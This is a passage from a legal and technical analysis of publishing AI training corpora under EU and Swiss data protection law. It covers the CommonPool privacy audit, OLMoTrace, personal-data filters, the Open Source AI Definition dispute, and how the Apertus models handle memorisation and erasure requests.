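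A private publisher would usually rely on legitimate interest here as well. Letting scientists reproduce a result or letting the public check a developer's work is a legitimate aim, so the dispute will be about necessity and the balancing test. Necessity depends on whether researchers could do the same work with a less open form of release. In the balancing test, the publisher has to account for an unlimited number of recipients whose intentions it does not know. Some safeguards that help a developer during training do not work here, such as output filters, which cannot protect people whose pages are in a corpus that anyone can download.

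Health data and other special categories of personal data are the hardest part of publishing a corpus. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB lets developers invoke the *GC and Others* ruling for sensitive data they collect incidentally, but only if they take measures to prevent its dissemination. Publishing the corpus disseminates whatever the filters missed. A developer that relied on the ruling for training could hardly rely on it for the release, and the release might weaken its case for the training. Developers can still invoke the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves.

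It helps the publisher somewhat if the page is still online. But a corpus brings together pages that were hard to find separately.

### Crawler, curator, host and downloader

Several organisations are usually involved in an open corpus. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) describes their roles for DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The non-profit Common Crawl archived the web pages. A group of researchers, the curators, extracted the images and captions, filtered them and compiled the dataset. The platform Hugging Face hosts it, and companies and scientists download it.

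The curator is most clearly a controller, since it chooses the sources and filters, and decides to publish the corpus. The crawler is responsible for its own archive and a downloader for its own copy, so neither can rely on the curator's legal basis. According to the EDPB's draft, organisations share responsibility if they jointly decided the purposes and means of the processing.

The draft guidelines cover only private bodies, and they do not address organisations that scrape data only to supply it to others. A non-profit archive or a public university that compiles a corpus is still subject to the GDPR if it falls within the regulation's territorial scope, but it has to work out from general principles how the rules apply.

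Many curators are also outside the EU. Hong and colleagues think the GDPR could still apply to American curators if regulators treat scraping European websites as monitoring people's behaviour, as they did with the facial recognition company Clearview AI. They describe enforcement against academic curators as "murky". The GDPR clearly applies to a European company that downloads the dataset, so regulators are likely to act against the downloader first.

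### What the Russmedia ruling may mean for hosts

The host's legal position became less secure in December 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in a case about a Romanian online marketplace for classified advertisements. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an unknown person placed an advertisement on the site, owned by Russmedia, falsely stating that a woman offered sexual services. The advertisement included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

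The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement because internet users could see it only through Russmedia's marketplace. A marketplace operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before they appear and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures against unlawful copying, and the EU liability exemption for hosting services does not release it from these duties.

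If the same duties applied in full to a platform that hosts datasets, it could not carry a web corpus. It would have to search billions of records for sensitive remarks and find out who wrote each one. It would also have to hinder copying, even though the service exists to let people download datasets.

The ruling could arguably extend to such platforms. Russmedia had reserved wide rights to reuse its customers' advertisements, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that, in the Court's view, much more limited activities can make a platform a controller, including deciding how long and in what form content appears, or organising its classification. A dataset host that sorts its collections by subject and displays sample records does something similar.

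Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, reads the ruling more narrowly. She is unsure how far the result depended on Russmedia's broad contractual rights, and thinks platforms with fewer rights over content might not be joint controllers. She also sees no general duty to monitor everything users upload. In her view, the decisive factors were that the data were manifestly sensitive, the advertisement was obviously harmful, its author was anonymous, and the platform spread such content for its own commercial purposes. A remark about Ms K.'s illness in a web corpus is sensitive but far from obvious, and curators mostly publish under their own names. A host could also argue that it is only a processor, storing the dataset on the curator's instructions. Taylor Wessing note that the judgment hardly discusses that role.

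A court might reasonably take a position between these readings and expect a host to act on what it can easily know. CommonPool's curators, for example, wrote in its documentation that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. A host that publishes such a statement cannot plausibly claim that it was unaware of the risk. The host could require curators to document their filters, restrict downloads of datasets with known problems, and offer people a working removal procedure. Korpisaari explains that the Court did not make platforms strictly liable for every later copy, and that they may show that their precautions were appropriate.

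The blog EU Law Analysis (2025) highlights the Court's remark that once data are openly online, others may copy them and deletion may become impossible. This applies even more to a dataset, because people download it to their own machines, where neither the host nor the curator can remove a record.

### Four forms of release

Whether a release is necessary and proportionate depends largely on its form. The four main forms differ in how they benefit an inspector and harm someone like Ms K.

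| Form of release | What an inspector gains | What a person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Can search, count and filter everything, and train a model on it | Anyone can keep a copy of her page, even after the original has gone |
| Page addresses with a rebuilding script | Sees the sources and can collect whatever is still online | Strangers learn where to find her page, but can get it only while it is online |
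| Gated download | The same as with full text, after approval | Fewer people get a copy, but nobody can supervise the copies |
| Search only | Can check particular passages, but not study the corpus as a whole | Someone who knows the right words may find her page |

Publishing the full text of a corpus is the most useful form of disclosure for science. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Its curators trained a small language model on the corpus to check the quality of their work. Other researchers can repeat such an experiment with one kind of source removed and see what changes. Other forms of public disclosure do not reliably allow this, although they expose people less.

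The second form is a list of addresses with software that fetches the content. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus published reconstruction scripts too. CommonPool is a table of image addresses, captions and some technical details. The images stay on their original websites, and everyone who runs the script scrapes the web again. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, 2.2 million times.

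This form gives people back some control, because later downloaders cannot get an image that its owner has deleted. When Hong and colleagues ran the script in April 2025, about two years after the curators had compiled the dataset, 21.4 per cent of the images failed to download. Dead links accounted for 35.4 per cent of the failures, and in another 19 per cent the website refused access. This is a serious defect for an inspector, since the missing images may have shaped models that companies trained earlier. The protection is also incomplete, because the captions remain in the table and earlier downloaders keep their copies of the images. The script honours prohibitions attached to single images but ignores a site's robots.txt file, so a site operator who objects to scraping would have to mark every image.

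Curators sometimes conclude from this design that they are not responsible for the content. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, an older dataset of the same type, one of its creators replied that they "are not hosting any of these images". This is a weak defence under the GDPR, because the captions can themselves be personal data and the curator chose which addresses to list. The searchable address lists that the EDPB recommends for transparency have the same problem, since anyone with a simple script can use one to download whatever is still online.

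With a gated download, the curator or host asks applicants who they are and what they plan to do with the data, and requires them to accept conditions. This deters the casually curious and leaves a record of who has the data, but it does not stop an approved user from leaking a copy. The protection depends on the checks, and a form that anyone can complete with an invented name adds almost none. Giving a selected auditor access is different because it does not involve publishing the corpus.

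### How a search-only tool works

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lets users search the training data of the OLMo models, which were developed by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. When a model has answered a question, the tool highlights passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows where they come from. It covers 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

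Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the developers prepare an index in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Because each step halves the list, about 40 steps are enough.

To select the passages most worth showing, the tool next multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which are long or contain rare words. It keeps 23 passages from an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the tests. For each passage, it retrieves up to ten documents and displays an 80-token excerpt from each, which the user can extend to 500 tokens. It also gives the original address of most web documents.

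These choices suit fact-checking but are worse for privacy. The tool is likely to favour passages that contain unusual surnames and telephone numbers, because these consist of rare combinations. Ms K.'s whole post would probably fit within five hundred tokens. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that the tool could make personal data in the corpus easier to find. Users search with the model's answer and cannot simply enter a name, which gives some protection, but they may be able to get round this by asking the model to repeat a sentence.

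Inspection also has limits, because OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, and a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code and found that it often failed to rank the true source first when variables had been renamed. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, it scored between 29.7 and 45.3 points below a rival method. A user who finds no match therefore cannot conclude that the model was not trained on the material.

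The Allen Institute also publishes the corpus behind the OLMo models, so its search tool makes already public data easier to inspect. But any developer could offer the same search over its own training data without publishing the corpus. For a company that considers full publication too risky, this is probably the most informative option short of releasing the documents in bulk.

### How filters look for personal data

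The curator will want to remove personal data before releasing the corpus in any form. Pattern filters detect such data by its format, such as an @ sign between two strings of characters for an email address. They are fast enough to process trillions of tokens, but they miss numbers written in words and cannot distinguish a telephone number from an order number of the same length.

Name recognition uses a small language model that labels words by their context, so it can distinguish a woman called Rose from the flower. It needs more computing power and makes more mistakes with rare names. It also cannot identify which names need protection, so a curator who deletes every name it finds will remove the names of politicians and novelists as well as Ms K's.

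Excluding entire websites removes even remarks without a recognisable format, because the filter doesn't have to identify them individually. However, it also removes everything else on those sites and leaves any copies on other sites in the corpus.

A filter's recall is the share of the personal data that it finds, and its precision is the share of its finds that are personal data. If a corpus contains N telephone numbers and the filter has a recall of r, it leaves N × (1 − r) behind. With 10 million numbers and a recall of 99 per cent, 100,000 remain. To leave only 100, the filter would need a recall of 99.999 per cent. Running a second filter with 99 per cent recall would reduce the 100,000 to 1,000 if the two filters made unrelated errors, but they tend to miss numbers in the same unusual formats.

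A filter with low precision removes text that inspectors may need to see. In a corpus containing 10 million telephone numbers, a filter with 99 per cent recall and 90 per cent precision would remove 9.9 million of them, along with 1.1 million other strings, perhaps measurements or catalogue numbers. The curator can usually raise recall by making the filter flag more strings, but this damages more of the text that researchers want to examine.

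### The audit of CommonPool

CommonPool gives an idea of what remains after filtering. Its curators ran face-detection software so that the download script blurs faces by default. In their own tests, the software found 90.5 per cent of faces (recall), and 75.9 per cent of its detections were faces (precision). Amazon's commercial detector did better on both measures, with 93.8 and 86.1 per cent.

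Hong and colleagues used the default settings to download a random sample of 12.8 million entries, a thousandth of the dataset. They extracted the text visible in the images, then searched that text and the captions with keywords and with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns and name recognition. Presidio flagged so many harmless strings as identity or account numbers that the researchers used it only to find candidates. They counted an item only after a person had looked at it.

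The researchers found images of credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. To estimate how common CVs were, they searched for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and could download 3,634 of the matching images. Of these, 805 showed a legible CV that was not obviously fake. For 168 of the CVs, the researchers found an online profile or news report that matched the CV in at least three details, such as a middle name, a job title or a university. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so the whole dataset would contain an estimated 168,000 such CVs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. Some of the CVs disclosed a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

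The researchers also checked the curators' face detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Amazon's software detected a face and the curators' software did not. People reviewed these images and found real human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or errors. A rate of 854 in 100,000 corresponds to about 109 million images in CommonPool, with an interval from 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were so small that identification would be difficult, but the estimate excludes faces that both programs missed.

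Blurring faces addresses only one of the ways to identify someone. Some photographs contained hidden data from the camera, including precise coordinates and occasionally the owner's full name. The dataset also lists the position of each detected face so that a script can blur it. Anyone can turn off the blurring and use these positions to extract the faces.

The results suggest that excluding sites by category is a crude way to remove personal data. Images of children's passports and birth certificates came from news articles and blogs, while pages from websites that a commercial service had classified as safe for children mostly showed toys and cartoons. Of the 168 CVs, 134 came from three addresses belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. Excluding those addresses would have removed these CVs, but also all the harmless pictures there.

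The confidence intervals cover only sampling error. The search was mainly in English and relied on keywords, so the true numbers of documents are probably higher. A text corpus contains no faces, so its filters may perform better or worse than face-blurring software. But software is unlikely to find remarks like the one about Ms K.'s health more reliably than it finds faces.

### What the research rules allow

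Scientists have the best case for open corpora, and the GDPR gives research several privileges. Article 89 makes these conditional on safeguards for the people concerned. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), an April draft, set out who qualifies and what the safeguards are. The comment period ended on 25 June, according to Hogan Lovells' *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026).

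The EDPB looks at six factors:

- a methodical and systematic approach;
- adherence to ethical standards;
- verifiable results and openness to criticism;
- independent, qualified researchers;
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute something new.

A project that meets all six factors counts as research unless there is evidence to the contrary. A project that does not meet them all must explain why it should still count. Companies can qualify, and the EDPB gives the example of an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university and publishes the results. In its comments on the draft, Meta objected that the factors are not in the GDPR, whose recitals call for a broad reading of research that includes privately funded work. Meta is right about the recitals, but the EDPB treats the factors as indications, not conditions. In practice,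 a company whose work is mainly product development will have more to prove.

The EDPB gives research significant weight in the balancing test. Researchers may also reuse data collected for another purpose without showing that the two purposes are compatible, keep the data longer, and in some cases refuse erasure requests. They still need a lawful ground and, for health data, an exception under Article 9, such as a national research law or explicit consent.

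These privileges help much more with analysing a corpus than with publishing one. The EDPB allows research with directly identifying data only where this is strictly necessary. It adds in a footnote that publishing such data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as political science studies of politicians, or with the person's consent. The footnote concerns research results, but limits at least as strict should presumably apply to a curator who publishes identifying data about millions of private people. The EDPB (2026) also states in a factsheet that a researcher's duties last from project design until the dissemination of results and the storage of data.

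For collections that serve many projects, the EDPB expects rules on who gets access and why. Its example is a public agency with pseudonymised data about school pupils. Qualified researchers submit a plan, promise confidentiality and work in a remote environment from which they can download only aggregated figures. For data on pupils' health, they also need ethical approval.

An unrestricted download does not fit this model, because the curator cannot know whether the people downloading the corpus are scientists. CommonPool's curators said they intended it for academic research, yet its licence allows commercial use. A secure environment would solve that problem and still let other scientists check published findings, which the EDPB's third factor requires. It would be expensive for a corpus of trillions of tokens, since researchers would have to run their computations where the data are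 held, and someone would have to pay for it and decide who gets access.

The Digital Omnibus could relax some of these rules. Tampere University notes that the proposal would describe scientific research as a legitimate interest and add an exception to the duty to inform people. The university asked the EDPB to confirm that the current rules apply until any changes take effect.

### The dispute over the Open Source AI Definition

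The free software movement has debated whether a developer that withholds its training data may call its AI model open source. Software is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it, which requires the source code, but an AI model also depends on its training data. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It requires developers to release the model's parameters and the code for training and running it, but not necessarily the data.

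Developers must provide enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes a full description of all training data, even data they cannot share, covering where the data came from and how they were selected and filtered. Developers must also list all training data that are publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get them.

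Supporters argue that a stricter rule would exclude useful models for reasons their developers cannot change. A hospital that trains a model on patient records, for example, may not publish them even if it wants to. Critics reply that nobody can fully study or modify a model without its data, because a description does not let an outsider search the data for errors or retrain the model with a doubtful source removed. Some also fear that companies will claim they cannot share data that they merely prefer to keep secret.

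The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, took a stricter position in the same month. In its view, a machine learning application is free only if its training data are free as well. It accepted that there can be good moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. The application would then not be free, although using it might be excusable. Whether a developer acts properly is therefore a separate question from whether its model deserves the label, though people in the dispute often confuse the two.

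Data protection law strengthens the practical argument for the Open Source Initiative's compromise. If the label required publication of the full corpus, few developers could earn it in Europe with a model trained on the general web, because they could hardly justify publishing the personal data that their filters had missed. But a developer that follows the definition must still say where to obtain publicly available data, such as Ms K.'s forum page. If the developer does so precisely enough, this could amount to the second form of release, a list of addresses from which others can rebuild the corpus. The definition therefore gives much less protection to people whose data are already on the open web than to the hospital's patients, whose data need not be published.

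## Releasing an open model under Swiss law

Apertus, a family of language models from Switzerland, is more open than the Open Source AI Definition requires. Its developers released the weights, the training code, and scripts that anyone can use to rebuild the training corpus. Most of them work at ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, so their home law is the Swiss Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP). The FADP protects much the same interests as the GDPR but gives private developers more freedom, and it has separate rules for federal bodies.

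### What the FADP requires

The GDPR requires a controller to have a lawful ground for any processing of personal data. Under Swiss law, a private developer needs one only if the processing infringes the personality rights of the people concerned, which protect privacy, reputation and similar interests. Article 30 FADP lists three typical infringements: breaching the Act's principles (such as proportionality and purpose limitation), processing data against someone's express wishes, and disclosing sensitive data to third parties. Under Article 31, the developer can justify an infringement by consent, a statute, or an overriding private or public interest.

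| | GDPR | FADP, private developer | FADP, federal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Needs a lawful ground | May process data unless it infringes personality rights | Needs a statutory basis |
| Health data | Banned unless an exception applies | Allowed, but disclosing them to third parties needs a justification | As a rule, needs a basis in an act of parliament |
| Data the person made public | Lifts the ban on special categories, but a lawful ground is still necessary | Normally no infringement, unless she prohibited the processing | Can replace the statutory basis, unless she prohibited the processing |

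A Swiss company could normally use the forum post about Ms K.'s illness if she wrote it herself, but the leniency for public data does not apply if a former friend wrote it. A crawler cannot tell these cases apart. Rosenthal and Veraldi therefore consider this rule too unreliable to justify training as a whole, although it can help a developer defend against a particular person's claim (*Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht*, 2025).

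### Two Swiss views of AI training

Rosenthal and Veraldi are not neutral, because the Apertus technical report lists both as advisers and their law firm, VISCHER (2025), connects the analysis with a project of the ETH AI Center. They conclude that training a large language model usually breaches none of the Act's principles, so a private developer usually needs no justification. Thouvenin (2025), a law professor at the University of Zurich, writes in *Datenschutzrechtliche Herausforderungen bei der Entwicklung von KI-Modellen* that training regularly breaches at least one of them.

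Rosenthal and Veraldi disagree with Thouvenin most clearly about purpose limitation, which allows a controller to reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one. Rosenthal and Veraldi consider training compatible because the developer wants to learn how language works, not about Ms K. Thouvenin looks at the model's intended use. A hospital may use X-rays of broken bones to train a model that detects fractures, but a general-purpose model can serve any purpose, so training one is regularly incompatible with the reason people published their data.

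Thouvenin nevertheless reaches almost the same result, because he thinks the developer's interest normally outweighs that of the people concerned. He relies mainly on a provision for processing that does not aim at particular people, such as research or statistics (Article 31(2)(e)). One of its conditions is that nobody can identify the people concerned in the published results. Some scholars argue that a developer publishes its training data when it puts a model into use. Thouvenin disagrees, as long as technical measures make extracting the data so laborious that nobody is likely to try. This is harder to achieve with open weights, because users can remove any protection that is not built into the weights.

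Ms K. would have weaker rights under this reading of the FADP than under the GDPR. A general notice on the developer's website would be enough to inform her. She could demand erasure only if the developer had breached the Act, which Thouvenin thinks hardly ever happens. If she objected after training, the developer's interest would generally prevail because removing her data from the model would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. This last argument is troubling because it would let a developer benefit from having chosen a technology from which data is hard to remove.

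### Which laws bind ETH Zurich and EPFL

The two institutes are federal bodies, so they cannot rely on the overriding interests in Article 31 and need a statutory basis. Rosenthal and Veraldi find one in Article 36c of the ETH Act, which lets the institutes process personal data, including sensitive data, as far as a research project requires. The institutes must still comply with the FADP.

The argument depends on whether building a language model is research. Rosenthal and Veraldi say it is, because training extracts knowledge about language from texts, and because the institutes also study open questions such as what causes memorisation. They compare releasing a model to publishing a scientific paper. This is convincing for the experiments, but less so for a product that the developers maintain for general use. The wording "as far as required" also limits the institutes, since a project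 may need the text of a forum but not the names in it.

The AI Act also binds providers outside the EU. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but the Apertus developers want wide adoption and act as if the Act applies. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 14 July 2026 as the date on which Apertus 1.5 entered the EU market. The institute, a partnership of ETH Zurich and EPFL, did not fill in the field for an authorised representative in the EU. This may be correct, because the Act exempts providers of open-source models from appointing one unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The larger Apertus 1.5 model took about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below that threshold, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter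 and token (6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion).

It is less clear whether the GDPR applies to the institutes. Offering Apertus to people in the EU can bring the institutes within its scope, even though the model is free. But the GDPR would then cover only processing related to that offer, and most people whose data is in the corpus are not users. An authority could still argue that the training is related to the offer, because the institutes could not offer the model without training it on those people's data. If that argument succeeded, the institutes could not use Article 36c of the ETH Act as a legal basis, because the GDPR recognises a public task only if EU or member state law provides for it. They would probably have to rely on legitimate interest and find an exception that allows them to process health data. A company in the EU that runs Apertus is subject to the GDPR whether or not the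 institutes are.

### The commissioner's position and the planned AI rules

The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC) has taken a clear but general position on AI. Its *Current data protection legislation is directly applicable to AI* states that the FADP already covers AI without a special rule. The FDPIC first said this in November 2023 and updated the statement in May 2025. Its *AI and data protection* (2025) adds that manufacturers, providers and users must give people the greatest possible control over their data, from the development stage onward. Mondaq's *FDPIC confirms direct applicability of data protection law to AI* also mentions rights to transparency, to object to automated processing and to have a human review automated decisions.

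In August 2023, the commissioner joined data protection authorities from several continents in a statement on scraping. They reminded social media companies that personal data remain protected even when publicly accessible, and that platforms must guard against unlawful scraping. The statement does not settle when a developer may scrape data for training. Thouvenin would like the commissioner to state in a guideline that training generally serves an overriding interest, or that putting a model into use does not count as publishing results.

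Switzerland has no counterpart to the AI Act. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to regulate AI sector by sector, according to IPI's *Copyright issues relating to the training and use of artificial intelligence*. A month later Switzerland signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The government plans to change Swiss law as far as necessary to ratify the convention, and has ordered a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, existing laws still govern AI and no specific labelling duty applies. Thouvenin also proposes adding AI training to the FADP's list of typical overriding interests, much as the EU's Digital Omnibus would add AI development to the GDPR's rules on legitimate interest.

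### How the Apertus developers filtered their corpus

The first version of Apertus appeared in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Most of the text came from public datasets derived from Common Crawl.

Their most unusual measure was to apply robots.txt files retroactively. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in force when the crawler visited, so a site that blocks AI crawlers today cannot withdraw pages copied years ago. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked websites by the amount of text they contributed and selected the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If it blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked content from all crawls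 between 2013 and 2024. Respecting these later objections removed only about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones.

The measure protects site operators better than the people mentioned on their sites. If the forum with Ms K.'s page was too small to be in the top million, the developers did not check it. If it had closed by January 2025, it had no robots.txt file, and the developers treated its pages as usable. Nobody would then be left to block crawlers or delete the original page at Ms K.'s request.

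For version 1.5, the developers used data up to April 2026 but kept the January 2025 list of robots.txt files. A website operator who first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 could keep them away from new pages but could not rely on this list to remove older copies.

The filter for personal data is much simpler. It finds email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers by their format and replaces each with a marker. It does not look for telephone numbers, names or remarks about health, so all three details on Ms K.'s page would get through. The developers did not filter mathematical texts and computer code because too many harmless strings there look like personal data. They describe the filter as a best effort for hundreds of terabytes of text, which is fair, but such a limited filter is weak support for their claim to have removed personally identifiable information "to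 ensure privacy".

The filter also does less than their legal advisers' argument assumes. Rosenthal and Veraldi write that the sentences a model learns from about private people must be realistic but need not be true. A model can learn how people write about birthdays just as well from an invented sentence such as "Peter Muster was born on 1 January 1980". Developers could therefore black out or replace most personal details without harming the model. Rosenthal and Veraldi accept that some details will remain, because nobody can check such a corpus by hand, but only if developers have first made a reasonable automated effort to remove them. Software can black out telephone numbers, addresses and names, for example, according to Rosenthal and Veraldi.

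### Training the model to memorise less

The developers also changed the training method. Training normally compares the model's prediction with every actual next token and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Apertus uses a variant called the Goldfish objective, which leaves about one token in 50 out of this comparison. The model still receives the skipped token as input but doesn't learn to predict it at that point. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict the missing token without that training, and a wrong prediction tends to lead it away from the original.

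The software skips the same tokens in every identical copy of a passage, because the model would eventually learn all of the tokens if it skipped different ones each time. To decide whether to skip a token, the software applies a hash function to the 50 tokens before it. A hash function turns any text into a short code and always gives the same code for the same text.

The Goldfish objective works better for long passages than for short facts. If the software skips 2 per cent of tokens more or less at random, a passage of n tokens has a probability of 0.98ⁿ of containing no skipped token. For a page of 500 tokens, this is practically zero. For a sentence of 15 tokens, such as one that gives Ms K.'s name and illness, it is about 74 per cent. At 50 tokens it is still 36 per cent, so the Swiss National AI Institute overstates the effect when it writes that the technique "disables verbatim memorization"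 of anything longer than 50 tokens. The model will not necessarily memorize a sentence that contains no skipped token, but the Goldfish objective does nothing to prevent it.

To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, into the corpus between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the trained model the beginning of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. Their main measure was the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, as a share of the original. The larger model averaged 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times, hardly more than the 0.178 it averaged on passages it had never seen. The result also held when the model chose its words more randomly.

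The method failed for 22 of the 10,672 passages, those with a score of at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous texts, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these with slightly different line breaks or spacing. One changed token produces a different code, so the software skips different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

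The tests are good evidence that Apertus rarely reproduces long texts verbatim, which matters most for copyright. They are weaker evidence for data protection because they did not measure whether the model retains short facts about private people or repeats them in other words. The 22 failures also suggest that Ms K. would be most at risk if several sites had copied her forum page in different layouts, because the model would have been trained on her details more often and the Goldfish objective would have protected them less.

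### Rebuilding the corpus

The developers released scripts that download the public datasets and apply the same filters. According to the OSAI Index, which compares how open AI models are, the release also includes lists of the domains that block AI crawlers. A website operator can therefore check whether the developers recorded its objection to crawling, which no summary of the corpus would show. For version 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute also promises to gather all the datasets it republishes in one collection.

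These scripts give people less protection than the image lists of CommonPool. A CommonPool user gets an image only if it is still online. The Apertus scripts mostly start from datasets such as FineWeb-2, which contain the text of the pages, so a user would still get Ms K.'s page after the forum had closed. Even if the developers removed the page from their own version, anyone could still find it in the source dataset. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the information page for the larger first model, refers people who want their data removed to the owners of the datasets or to the developers. To have the page removed everywhere, Ms K. would have to contact both.

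The release is also hard to reconcile with part of the advisers' analysis. Rosenthal and Veraldi accept that a developer may keep its training data after training for research, evidence or transparency, but only if the developer restricts access to it. Scripts that leave storage to others are easier to defend on this point than a collection the institute publishes itself.

Openness about the corpus has not guaranteed a good public summary under the AI Act. The first version's summary received the best grades in AIAL's January 2026 assessment, but the group's *Apertus v1.5* gives the new version's summary only C and C+. One likely reason is that the institute ticked the box for using crawlers but gave none of the details the form then requires.

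### The output filter that never came

The developers cannot simply delete a passage from weights that thousands of people may have downloaded, so for the first version they announced an output filter. According to the usage policy quoted in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the institute would regularly provide a file of hash values that users "can apply as an output filter". The file would reflect the deletion requests the institute had received, and Swiss AI strongly advised users to download and apply it every six months.

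The policy does not explain the filter's design, but hash values suggest how it could work. The developers would compute a code, or hash, for each name or passage that someone wanted removed and publish only the codes. A user's software would compute codes for the corresponding parts of each answer and block any that matched. Unlike a plain list, the file would not reveal who had asked for deletion or what they wanted to hide.

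Hashing protects the people on the list only partly. Nobody can calculate a telephone number directly from its code, but there are only ten million seven-digit numbers. An ordinary computer can compute the codes for all of them in seconds and look for a match, and it can do the same with a directory of names. A secret key would prevent this, but every user would need the key to run the filter. The file would therefore contain personal data for anyone able to test likely names.

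Matching is the other difficulty. A code for Ms K.'s full name would miss her initials or a different spelling, and it would block harmless statements about other women with the same name. A code for the whole sentence about her illness would not block those statements, but it would fail as soon as the model changed a word. A filter could combine codes, for instance by blocking an answer only if it contained both the name and the illness. That would be more precise, but the developers would have to store the illness in coded form.

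At the end of July 2026, the developers had still not provided the filter. For version 1.5, they instead try to meet deletion requests by updating the filters for the training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. They advise users to download the new weights every six months.

In principle, new weights are better than a filter because users don't have to run anything extra and can't switch the protection off. But the developers made version 1.5 by continuing to train the first version, using 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion more for the larger one. If the first version had retained information about Ms K.'s illness, removing her page from the new data would only prevent further training on it. Continued training might erase the information, but the developers would have to test this. To be sure that a model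 had learned nothing from her page, they would have to train it from the beginning without that page.

### Who is responsible when users ignore an update

The usage policy for the first version of Apertus describes users as independent controllers of any personal data they process with the model. This is partly correct, because a company that runs the model decides what to use it for and is responsible for the answers it stores or passes on. But who counts as a controller depends on who actually decides about the processing, and the developers chose the sources, the filters and the form of release. They cannot transfer responsibility for those choices through a usage policy.

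The policy also does not reach everyone. To download version 1.5, users have to accept its terms and leave contact details. But the model's Apache 2.0 licence allows redistribution, and according to the forum discussion, someone who receives an unmodified copy from another user has to comply only with that licence. Others publish converted versions, such as Hugging Face's *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only version whose maker chose to repeat the original's acceptance step. Users of such a version depend on its maker to pass on new weights.

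Rosenthal and Veraldi think it reasonable to expect people to ask for a filter on a model's output instead of a ban on training, as they already do with search engines. The comparison works for a chatbot that one company operates, though it is much weaker for open weights, because Ms K. can write to a handful of search engines but cannot find everyone who has downloaded Apertus. Thouvenin thinks a company that merely uses a model usually holds no personal data in it, because it has neither an interest in extracting the data nor the means to do so with reasonable effort. If so, Ms K. would have no right to ask any such company she did find what the model contains.

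EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the cantonal administration of Ticino is installing Apertus on its own computers to translate confidential documents.

An outdated copy of the model would probably do Ms K. no harm in a translation tool, which is unlikely to mention her unless she appears in the document, but a public chatbot running on the same weights could disclose her illness to anyone who asked about her.

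If that happened, the chatbot's operator would be the first to be held responsible. Under the FADP, a private operator that discloses health data to third parties needs a justification, and it would struggle to find one if it had ignored an update meant to prevent the disclosure. An operator in the EU would face the stricter rules of the GDPR. The developers would remain responsible for training and releasing the model, and for handling the request they received. The commissioner's statement supports this division of responsibility, since it addresses manufacturers, providers and users.

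The developers could do more to get updates to users. They already collect the email addresses of people who download version 1.5 from the official page, so they could email those people when new weights reflect deletion requests. They could also withdraw old versions from that page, or at least mark them as outdated. These steps wouldn't reach every copy, but they would shift some of the responsibility from users who have never heard of Ms K. to the developers, who know about her request.

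## Answering an erasure request after training

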